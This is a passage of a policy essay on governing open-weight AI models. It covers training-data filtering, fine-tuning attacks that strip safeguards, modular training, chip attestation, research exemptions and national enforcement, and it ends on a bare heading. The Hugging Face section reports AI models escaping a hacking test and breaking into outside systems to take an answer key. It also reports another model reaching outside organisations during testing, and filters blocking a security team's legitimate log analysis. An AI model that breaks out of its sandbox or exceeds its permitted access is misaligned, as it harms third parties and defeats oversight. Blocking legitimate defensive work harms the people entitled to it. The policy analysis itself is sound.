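A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. Filtering therefore does little to stop a model from using facts that a web search would turn up, though the model adds less danger there because people can search for themselves.

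Filtering also seems to work much better for removing facts than for changing manners or attitudes. Models trained without toxic text have not been consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a bad request. If they are right, filtering could remove a model's knowledge of a laboratory method but could not stop it from insulting the king of Thailand.

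Filtering training data is harder for cybersecurity than for biology because programmers need to know how software fails to write it well. Constantin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at exploiting software flaws after Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

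### Training a model to resist changes

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but tries to make its safe behaviour hard to remove. Typically, the developer simulates an attack during training by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be harmful, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still behave safely after such an attack. The developer repeats this many times.

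These methods did poorly in the newest benchmark. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with published defences, against nine kinds of modification. It scored how harmful the models' answers were from 0 to 1 and counted only modifications that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general-ability test. Every model's worst score was above 0.74. Most of the models had at most 8 billion weights, but preliminary tests at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

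Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' scores on the general-ability test from around 40% to below 10%, but the harmful answers mostly came back. The most promising defence lowered one model's average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. The benchmark did not cover models with filtered training data, so its results are not evidence against filtering.

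Newer defences do better, at least on favourable tests. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which simulates longer attacks during training. On three measures, attacks against it succeeded 18%, 18% and 27% of the time, rates 53% to 68% lower than for the next-best method. But when the researchers attacked with a different set of harmful examples, they succeeded 71% of the time on one of the measures, compared with 76% against ordinary safety training.

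The attacker also decides how long to continue the hostile training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models and found that harmfulness rose in all 72 runs as this training went on. It concludes that most current defences delay an attack without preventing it. A standard that required a model to withstand, say, 1,000 steps would be easy to write and could be the same everywhere, but a regulator would learn little from a pass about what happens after 2,000.

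### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A developer who filters the training data gets a single model with a fixed set of abilities. Offering virologists a version that knows virology would mean training another model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. AE Studio, an American technology company, carried out the work with Anthropic. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

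Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the network for each dangerous subject. When the training text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights learn from it only some of the time (about half of the batches in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights, or leave it in for trusted users.

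Roland and colleagues tested four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run yields 16 models. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and general performance stayed close to normal. The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects.

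A model can still perform to some degree on a topic that has been removed. The researchers scored performance by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to match it, so a score of 1 means that nothing is missing. In an early experiment with children's stories, a topic they kept scored 0.99. A topic they removed still scored 0.61, because stories on different topics share so much ordinary language. With filtering, the removed topic scored 0.65.

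When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM did much better than filtering, with removed subjects scoring 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering (lower is better). Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that module. A method that works with missing labels would be valuable because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

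The evidence on hostile fine-tuning is more limited. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers expect that an attacker with more data could recover some of the knowledge. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks, and did not study the effect of a developer later training the model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's Claude models uses GRAM and that perhaps none ever will. It adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

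### The sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues set out sixteen unsolved technical problems, which they group by the stage of a model's life.

| Stage | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which harms filtering works for; how to filter across languages, media and larger datasets; when dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data |
| Training | How to make a model forget durably; how to change its beliefs without side effects; how to stop it using harmful information that it looks up |
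| Testing | How to build a rigorous benchmark; which modifications represent the worst case; how to identify the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to protect the private part of a model split between user and developer; how to make split models fast and cheap; whether locked hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | How to make identifying marks survive modification; how to tell which model another descends from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

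The last problem in the table would make an international rule especially hard to enforce. Suppose all countries agreed to keep certain virology papers out of training data. Inspectors could question the finished model, but a model trained on the papers might withhold the correct answers, and inspectors could not tell from the weights which documents had been used. In principle, a developer could supply a cryptographic proof that it had excluded the papers, but Casper and colleagues say that producing one for a model with billions of weights currently takes far too much computation.

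Countries would also have to agree on what to exclude from training data without publishing a list that would help attackers find dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents they filtered out private as a precaution. Governments could perhaps agree on a public description of the subject and share the detailed filter only with developers, but then outsiders could not check whether it also removed material for political reasons. The filter would also need to work in many languages, since one built from English terms could miss the Russian version of a paper it would block in English.

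Developers have said little about most of these methods. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training the model to resist modification. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but if a standard required training models to resist modification, developers would have no established method to follow.

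### Why a local file cannot follow local law

A rule that varies by country is even harder to build into the weights, because the rule that applies depends on where the user is. A language model running on a user's own computer produces its answer from its weights and its input. A developer could train it to follow German law when the input gives the user's location as Germany, but the user controls the input and can enter a false location.

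The language of a conversation does not reliably show where the user is. A model that applied Thai law to every conversation in Thai would restrict Thai speakers in California and miss insults to the king written in English. A separate program could look up the computer's internet address, but the user can delete the program or work offline. A model also cannot check whether someone who claims to be a doctor is one. Users can fool hosted services too, but the providers of those services control the check and can ask for a payment card or a passport.

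Publishing a different file for each country would not help much. With GRAM, a developer could release one version with the virology module in a country that allowed it and another without the module everywhere else. But anyone in the stricter countries could download the version with the module, so the other version would restrict only the people who chose to use it.

### Whether chips could check the location

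Even if a model file cannot establish where it is, the chip running it might be able to. In hardware attestation, a secure component in a chip produces a signed statement about the chip and what it is running, which someone else can verify. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access to open-weight models moves risk to where it is harder to see, and proposes attestation as an alternative. A multilateral body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system, and its tasks would include verifying any geographical limits declared for a model.

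Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on verified hardware. Chips would have to check in periodically or lose some of their abilities. Machines without an internet connection could instead use a licence that the chip verifies locally and the owner renews from time to time.

This would require new chips and the cooperation of a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Older chips would keep working for years with little or no control. Existing secure environments can protect smaller models, but most of these environments run on ordinary processors. In one test that Gomes cites, graphics chips were on average 12 times faster, so the largest models cannot yet run this way at a practical speed. To enforce a national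 rule on everyone, the system would also have to include home computers, which run many smaller open-weight models.

A more basic difficulty is that ordinary weights will run on any suitable chip, even one whose location cannot be verified. To enforce a national rule, the chip would have to identify the model and block it, even after someone had fine-tuned it or merged it with another. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can erase current identifying marks. The developer could instead lock the weights to approved chips, but Casper and colleagues would not call that an open-weight release, because users could not run the full model independently. They think hardware locking might at best be useful in niche applications.

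Gomes acknowledges that these controls could harm privacy and civil liberties. Governments could use them to watch legitimate research, favour particular companies or cut off opponents' computing. Gomes would therefore require that several parties authorise any shutdown, that nobody can secretly alter the audit logs, that the rules expire unless renewed, and that civil society groups have a formal role. These protections would help, but a national content rule would need more intrusive checks than a record of large training runs. Enforcing it would require tracking where each chip was and, if the rule had exceptions, who was using it. That would remove one of the main reasons for a hospital or a law firm to run a model on its own machines.

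### Which rules a file can carry

The main safeguard a developer can build into a model's weights today is to leave out certain knowledge, which is then missing in every country. This suits detailed knowledge of how to make biological or chemical weapons, which most governments want to keep from the public and ordinary users rarely need. China's Framework 2.0 already suggests keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training. Filtering training data is poorly suited to subjects on which national laws conflict, such as growing cannabis.

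Filtering can deprive legitimate users of useful knowledge even when all governments agree on it. The 8% of documents that O'Brien and colleagues discarded included a lot of harmless science, and a vaccine researcher may need the virology that a filter removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a full one to trusted users. It still describes filtering as the safer option while safeguards added later remain weak. An open-weight developer could also keep the full version private, but its model would then be only partly open.

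Governments could also use filtering for censorship, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns. A massacre is a matter of fact, so a developer could leave it out of the training data much as it could leave out a laboratory method. People who knew about the gap could fill it fairly easily, since accounts of historical events are much easier to find than instructions for weapons. But many users would not know that anything was missing. They can tell from a refusal that the model is withholding something, whereas a model that was never trained on an event may describe the period without mentioning it.

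## Exceptions for legitimate research

Almost any safety rule needs a research exception, a clause that lets researchers or testers do what the rule otherwise forbids, because people who protect others from a danger often have to handle it. Vaccine researchers study which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, and their findings would also interest someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous. Security testers write attack code to find out whether a flaw in a client's system is serious. The surest way to learn whether an image model will produce sexual images of children is to prompt it for them, but in many countries a tester who generates such an image has committed a crime.

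Research exceptions are harder to apply to open-weight models because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same model, whether or not they qualify.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 showed what can happen when a safeguard has no working exception. Hugging Face, the weight-sharing site, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend. An AI agent system ran the entire attack.

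The security team wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their commercial services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

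The intrusion came from a research project. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a hacking test, and had reduced their refusals of cyber tasks for the test. The models broke out of the test environment and went to Hugging Face for the answer key. OpenAI had thus made a research exception for its own test, but the people investigating the damage had none they could use in time.

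This is one incident, and the main account comes from a company that hosts open-weight models and benefits if security teams decide they need such models. It shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but not how often they do. Hugging Face also found a substitute quickly. The headline of *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) blames the guardrails of American models for obstructing the company's defence, but Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised security teams to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

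But the substitute, GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model at hacking before Kimi K3. A release rule strict enough to keep it from criminals would also have kept it from Hugging Face.

### What an exception can attach to

Legislators can attach an exception to a person, a purpose, an activity or a published object. Their choice determines what somebody has to check.

| Attached to | What somebody has to check | Example | Main weakness |
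|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Who they are and whether they have permission | The UK's authorised testers | Leaves out capable people who have no permission |
| A purpose | What the work is for | The EU's exclusion for models built only for scientific research | People can misstate their purpose or change it later |
| An activity | What they are doing, and at what stage | The EU's exclusion for testing before release | The activity can have effects outside the laboratory |
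| A published object | Whether it is already public | The US export exclusion for published information | Protects dangerous material once somebody publishes it |

Countries have occasionally agreed on the wording of an exception. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added hacking tools to its common control list. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. In 2017 the members exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks.

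The exemption is an encouraging precedent because dozens of governments accepted one text for an activity that looks a lot like attacking. But China is not a member, and each member applies the list through its own law. The exemption also only removes the need for a government licence, and does not require a company to let an attack log through its filters.

### The EU exemption and laboratories' internal tests

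The EU's AI Act contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

These exclusions do not cover all of a company's internal work. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) distinguishes testing a model from using it within the company, for example in the legal or personnel department. He argues that testing probably falls outside the Act, but that internal use probably brings the model under it unless the company built and uses the model only for scientific research. He considers the question open, partly because the Act, unlike California's SB 53, does not explicitly mention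 internal use.

The dispute became practical in the summer of 2026, when, besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

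Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks the Act does not apply to these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as telling Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but thought the Act became enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

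The Commission had suggested a broader theory in September, telling the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. It planned to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He said the EU would need to update the law if the exemption really covered escaped models.

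Scannell's reading seems closer to the Act's wording, because the definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial, which fits an accident poorly. The Commission has the better argument about purpose, since legislators exempt laboratory work assuming it stays in the laboratory. There may also be a narrower route. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Pistillo notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. As of 6 December the Commission had opened no formal investigation, though Bloomberg's sources expected a decision that month or in January.

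For open-weight models, a research exemption has to cover worst-case tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, which are among the riskiest anyone runs. A reasonable exemption would require the tester to contain the model properly, and governments everywhere could word that requirement in much the same way.

The exemption for testing ends at publication, because a developer that offers weights for download in the EU has placed the model on the market. A "research only" label probably does not exempt the model under Article 2(6), because the developer cannot limit downloads to researchers. Outside researchers have less to worry about, because a university that fine-tunes K3 as an experiment will almost never use enough compute to become its provider under the Act.

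### American export rules on published information

The main exception in American export law is for published material. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover most information and software that someone has made public without restricting its further distribution, and posting it on an open website counts as making it public.

The regulations also exclude the results of "fundamental research", meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. Universities rely on this exclusion because explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in the United States can count as exporting it to the student's home country. Without the exclusion, many laboratories would need licences for their own staff.

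The exclusion for published information is very generous to open weights, and it creates an odd incentive to publish a model rather than share it privately. Suppose a government requires a licence to export the weights of a model with extensive knowledge of virology. A laboratory would need the licence to send the weights privately to three vaccine researchers in Brazil, but not to post them for the whole world. The rescinded January 2025 rule on closed weights would have worked this way, and China's October 2026 draft has a similar exclusion.

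The exclusion has exceptions. In 2020 the Commerce Department kept control over computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun, even when someone posts them online. It could perhaps treat the weights of a very dangerous model similarly. Courts would then have to decide how far the First Amendment protects weights, and such a rule would not affect copies already abroad.

Governments can also apply similar exceptions differently. In 2012 two teams were preparing to publish experiments that made forms of H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing his team's results in *Science*, although European export rules exempt basic scientific research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling what the exemption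 covered. The United States also exempted research, and it treated the exemption as covering the other team's paper, which Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin published in *Nature* without an export licence.

### Authorised testers in the United Kingdom

The British exception applies to people who test AI models for sexual images of children. These testers need explicit protection because UK law is unusually strict and makes it a crime to create such an image, even with a computer. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that, as a result, AI companies could not tell when their safeguards had failed or check whether a repair had worked.

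The bill on models that produce child sexual abuse (CSA) images became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The new offence covers any "CSA image-generator" and carries a maximum sentence of five years. Another part of the Act lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers. The government brought the power to authorise testers into force on 29 June, but as of August it had not brought the new offence into force. Starting with the testing power makes sense because testers already risked prosecution under the older laws on images.

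#### Who may test, and for what

The Act allows the Secretary of State to make regulations and then authorise individuals or organisations under them, rather than listing who qualifies. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. Until the Secretary of State has made regulations and authorised a tester under them, that tester has no defence under this part of the Act, however good their reasons.

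An authorised tester may investigate whether somebody has built or adapted a technology, such as a fine-tuned model found on an offenders' forum, to create prohibited material. The tester may also check whether a technology, such as a popular general-purpose image generator, can be used to create it. The regulations can provide for conditions, fees, and the suspension or withdrawal of an authorisation, and can make it a crime to break the conditions.

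The defence also covers offences involving extreme pornography and the creation of intimate images of adults without their consent. It does not cover the separate offence of supplying a tool for making fake intimate images, so a colleague who passes such a tool to an authorised tester may need another defence. It is also unclear how much work beyond testing the defence would protect. A researcher who keeps the images to train a detection program could argue that this is done "in connection with" testing, but a cautious lawyer would want the regulations to settle the point.

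#### A tester, a host and a developer in three countries

Suppose an authorised tester works for a British charity, the model's developer is French, and an American site hosts the weights. The tester downloads the file to a computer in Britain and tries to make the model produce illegal images. The British authorisation covers this work as long as the tester follows its conditions.

If the tester instead runs the model on the host's computers, the images are created in the United States, where a British authorisation has no force. American federal law has a much narrower defence that is useless for a systematic test, because it covers only people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police.

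The tester then wants the developer to repair the model. Sending the images to France could be a crime there, so it is sensible to send a description of the method and the failure rate instead. The developer has to repeat the test to check the repair, and it needs a defence in French law to do so. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate this material, but according to its recitals, the ban should not prevent testing where national law provides a defence. The exception may therefore differ among the 27 member states, even though the ban applies in all of them.

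An American host that stores the file in America is subject mainly to American law, though a British court might have to decide whether offering the download to people in Britain amounts to supplying it there. The offence under the British Act also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad. The Act protects internet services that store a user's file without knowing that it is an image-generator, provided they remove it promptly once they know. If the host deletes the file, other testers can no longer get it from that site.

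The French company would probably be safe in Britain if it had published an ordinary image model that someone else later altered, because the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the new offence will not criminalise AI developers.

The example shows that a national exception can work quite well for open weights, because a researcher needs permission only where they work, while a ban has to hold wherever the file goes. The tester can download the whole model, so every step except the repair can take place in Britain under British law. A closed model would be harder to test this way, since the images would pass through the developer's computers, possibly in another country.

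### Why the exception depends on checking people

The British law's exception for legitimate research works because the law regulates what people do with the model. A safeguard inside the weights cannot have such an exception, because a downloaded model cannot verify who is using it.

A research exception can therefore work only where someone still controls something the researcher needs. That could be a file the developer has not published, an account on a hosted service, or protection from prosecution. Whoever controls it has to decide which applicants are genuine.

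National institutions do most of this checking. Universities vouch for their staff, biosafety committees approve experiments, and police forces hold criminal records. The United States has one of the most developed systems for dangerous pathogens, in which the FBI checks the background of anyone who will have access to a listed pathogen or toxin. The law also bars access for most citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. An Iranian vaccine researcher visiting an American laboratory could therefore be denied access because of nationality, whatever the quality of the research.

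Two countries could adopt this rule word for word and still approve different people, because each would use its own records and list of hostile states. Many countries have no institution that could assess an AI researcher, and independent security researchers often have no employer to vouch for them. Who has the authority to call research legitimate is partly a political question, but even governments that agreed on the answer would need offices, records and staff to apply it.

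### Managed access

A developer can support legitimate research by keeping the weights private and giving vetted users accounts with fewer restrictions. It then keeps control that it would lose by publishing the weights. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations try its Mythos model before a wider release.

The drawback is that a private company decides who counts as a legitimate user. European officials pressed Anthropic about Mythos in the spring of 2026. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was set to become the first EU body to receive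 it. An American company was thus deciding when a European public agency could study a tool that officials feared might threaten European computer systems. Anthropic may have had good reasons for caution, but a government that depends on such decisions has little control over its own defence.

Managed access would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had arranged it in advance. The attack took place over a weekend, so an approval that took a week would have been little help while the intruder was stealing credentials. Hugging Face would also have had to send the attack log, which contained those credentials, to another company.

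Some research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers can do little through an ordinary account to study what happens inside a network or how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. Atkinson (2025) criticizes special treatment for open AI in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, but lists stable experiments and reproducible results among open AI's real benefits to science. If a provider changes a hosted model halfway through a study, nobody can repeat the first half.

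Managed access also works only until someone publishes a similar model. Vetting users of Mythos Preview gave defenders roughly half a year before GLM-5.3 nearly caught up. That time is useful for repairing software, but a research exception cannot rely on managed access permanently.

### A separate version for researchers

A developer could publish a model without the dangerous knowledge and keep a fuller version for approved researchers. Modular training might make this affordable, since one training run can produce both versions. Researchers could then fine-tune and inspect the fuller version in ways that an ordinary account does not allow.

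A single leak would make the restricted version public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. The leak did little harm because LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards. A similar leak of a model that Meta had judged too dangerous to publish could not have been undone.

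The risk of a leak grows with the number of groups that hold the file. If each approved group has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 10 groups is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If 50 countries each approve four groups, the chance among all 200 is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a scheme that is fair to researchers in many countries is hard to keep secure.

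The alternative is to keep the file on guarded computers and let researchers run their experiments there. National statistics offices already do something similar with confidential records, which approved researchers can analyse but not take away. This would greatly reduce the risk of leaks. However, researchers would have to wait for computer time and accept supervision, and those in countries without such a facility would depend on a foreign one. The government hosting the computers could also exclude another country's scientists during a political dispute.

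### Legal safe harbours

A legal safe harbour is a promise that researchers who follow certain rules will not face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked AI companies to commit to not suing outsiders who test their models in good faith, and to not closing the testers' accounts for breaking usage rules. It suggested that companies could decide who qualified by relying on independent bodies such as universities, or by offering a fair appeal to people whose accounts they had suspended.

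The proposal is most useful to researchers who test closed models, because developers can close their accounts. Someone who runs K3 at home has no account for Moonshot to close, but still risks breaking a licence or a law. A company can waive its own legal claims but cannot waive a criminal prosecution.

Only governments can remove that risk, and they do it for their own territory. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or foreign governments. Belgium went further in 2023 with a law that protects people who probe a system for flaws, if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find. A Belgian researcher who tests a server in another country may still be breaking that country's law.

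Safe harbours can also become loopholes. If good intentions are enough, anyone can claim them after the fact. Atkinson therefore proposes a much narrower one, mainly with copyright, privacy and similar laws in mind. To qualify, an institution would have to meet four conditions:

1. It is a non-profit.
2. Its main purpose in the work is scientific research, not product development.
3. It releases its models and data only for non-commercial use, under licences that require others to share their versions on the same terms.
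4. It gives access only to verified researchers at non-profit institutions.

These conditions would be fairly easy to check, and governments could adopt the same four everywhere. But the fourth rules out an open-weight release, since the institution could no longer let just anyone download the file. The first excludes much work that most people would call legitimate, including vaccine research at pharmaceutical companies and nearly all commercial security testing. Hugging Face is a business, so it would not have qualified either.

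## Enforcing a national rule after the weights are published

Once a model is published, a government can no longer control the file, so it has to enforce any restrictions against the people and companies that handle it. These may include the developer, a hosting platform, a cloud provider, a business that sells a product built on the model, and the user. This is easier for a country to do with some of them than with others, and only the developer could have kept the file from spreading, by not publishing it.

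### From the developer to the user

| Point | What one country can do before publication | What it can do afterwards | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at home | Require tests or a licence, or forbid the release | Fine the developer or demand a corrected version | Developers abroad |
| Hosting platform | Require checks on uploads | Order it to remove copies | Foreign platforms and people who share files directly |
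| Cloud provider | Require reports of large training runs | Require identity checks or forbid it to run a named model | Foreign clouds and people with their own chips |
| Business using the model | Very little | Set rules for its products and fine it | People who run the model themselves |
| Individual | Nothing | Prosecute possession or misuse | Anyone the police do not find |

A government has the most power over a developer in its own territory before the weights are published, which is when China's export registration applies. After publication, the government can still fine the developer, which may influence the next release, but the developer can no longer shut the model down.

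Foreign developers are harder to reach. A country can exclude their paid services, but this may be a weak threat to a company whose customers already run its models on other companies' computers. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, as saying that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026), Uren expected the Trump administration to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what people may send to a listed company. If Moonshot were listed, it could lose access to American chips, but the listing would not by itself stop Americans from downloading Moonshot's weights.

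Hugging Face is an American company, so an American court could order it to delete a model. A platform can recognise exact copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and people modify popular models all the time. According to Cheung and Wang, Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba also runs its own platform, ModelScope, where an American order would not apply. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and Chinese developers get many of the same models from ModelScope and mirror sites.

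Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, because few people own the 64 AI chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 and most would have to rent them. Renting them would cost $192 an hour, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. A criminal group could afford this, but it would need an account with a cloud provider. Gomes cites a count of public cloud regions, the areas where cloud companies group their data centres. Only 30 countries had regions with suitable chips. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

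The US government has tried to use this concentration. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but it never finalized the rule. Two years later *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, described growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips. Such rules are better suited to controlling training than use. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a person running a finished model looks much like any other customer, and cloud companies do not normally inspect what their customers run.

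Businesses that offer a model to the public are easier to supervise. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act. The seven companies that sold access to K3 through OpenRouter could each filter requests and close accounts, which Moonshot cannot do for downloaded copies. Each country can require its own filters and make these businesses pay for damage. Gomes points out that companies deploying modified models can be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

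Country-specific rules work best when they apply to the products and services that use a model. They suit harms such as bad medical advice or unlawful advertising, where most of the damage comes from ordinary products. They do little against criminals, who can avoid filtered services. When Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights.

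Criminal law is almost the only way a government can enforce a rule on people who run a model privately. The new British offence of possessing a "CSA image-generator" is an example, and it will deter some people. But the police will usually find the file only if they have already seized the computer for another reason.

### Licences that exclude regions

Some developers have tried to keep their models out of a region by contract. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, grants no rights to the image-processing models to people who live in the EU or companies whose main place of business is there. Meta applied the same exclusion to Llama 4 in 2025. The exclusion does not apply to people who use a finished product containing the models, so an EU resident can use an American company's app built on these models but cannot lawfully build one.

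Tencent's exclusion is broader. The licence for several of its Hunyuan models "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". It also forbids using the models' outputs there.

Neither company presented the exclusion as a safety measure for Europeans. Meta had blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" when it announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models from the EU. Hugging Face blocked European internet addresses from downloading Meta's own copies of the Llama 3.2 image models, but other users posted copies without that block. Nobody appears to have measured how much these clauses reduced use in the excluded countries. Large companies with legal departments probably comply and hobbyists probably don't. Only the developer can enforce the licence, and Meta has little reason to sue individual users.

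The clauses may have more effect on who is responsible for the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a business that builds the model into a product for that market takes on the duties of the model's provider. A European start-up using Hunyuan could break Tencent's licence and also take on legal duties that would otherwise be Tencent's. The model would be just as dangerous, and the company responsible for it would know much less about how it was made.

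### The American rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on closed weights avoided these problems by exempting published weights. This was a sensible limit because a company with private weights knows where each copy is and chooses who receives one. A licensing officer can therefore assess the recipient and its country, which isn't possible for a public download with no particular recipient.

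WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that whether the controls excluded an open-weight model depended partly on its licence. American export law treats material as published only if people may pass it on without restriction, so a model whose licence forbade distribution in certain countries might not have counted as published. A developer that forbade distribution in Europe to avoid European regulation could then have needed an American export licence.

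The rule also covered some private models that companies derived from published ones. According to the National Law Review, a derived model lost the exclusion if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used for the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Like the EU's compute limit for people who modify a model, the rule would have applied to a company that largely rebuilt an open model but not to a person who removed its safeguards. The government rescinded the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody learned how well it would have worked.

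### The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

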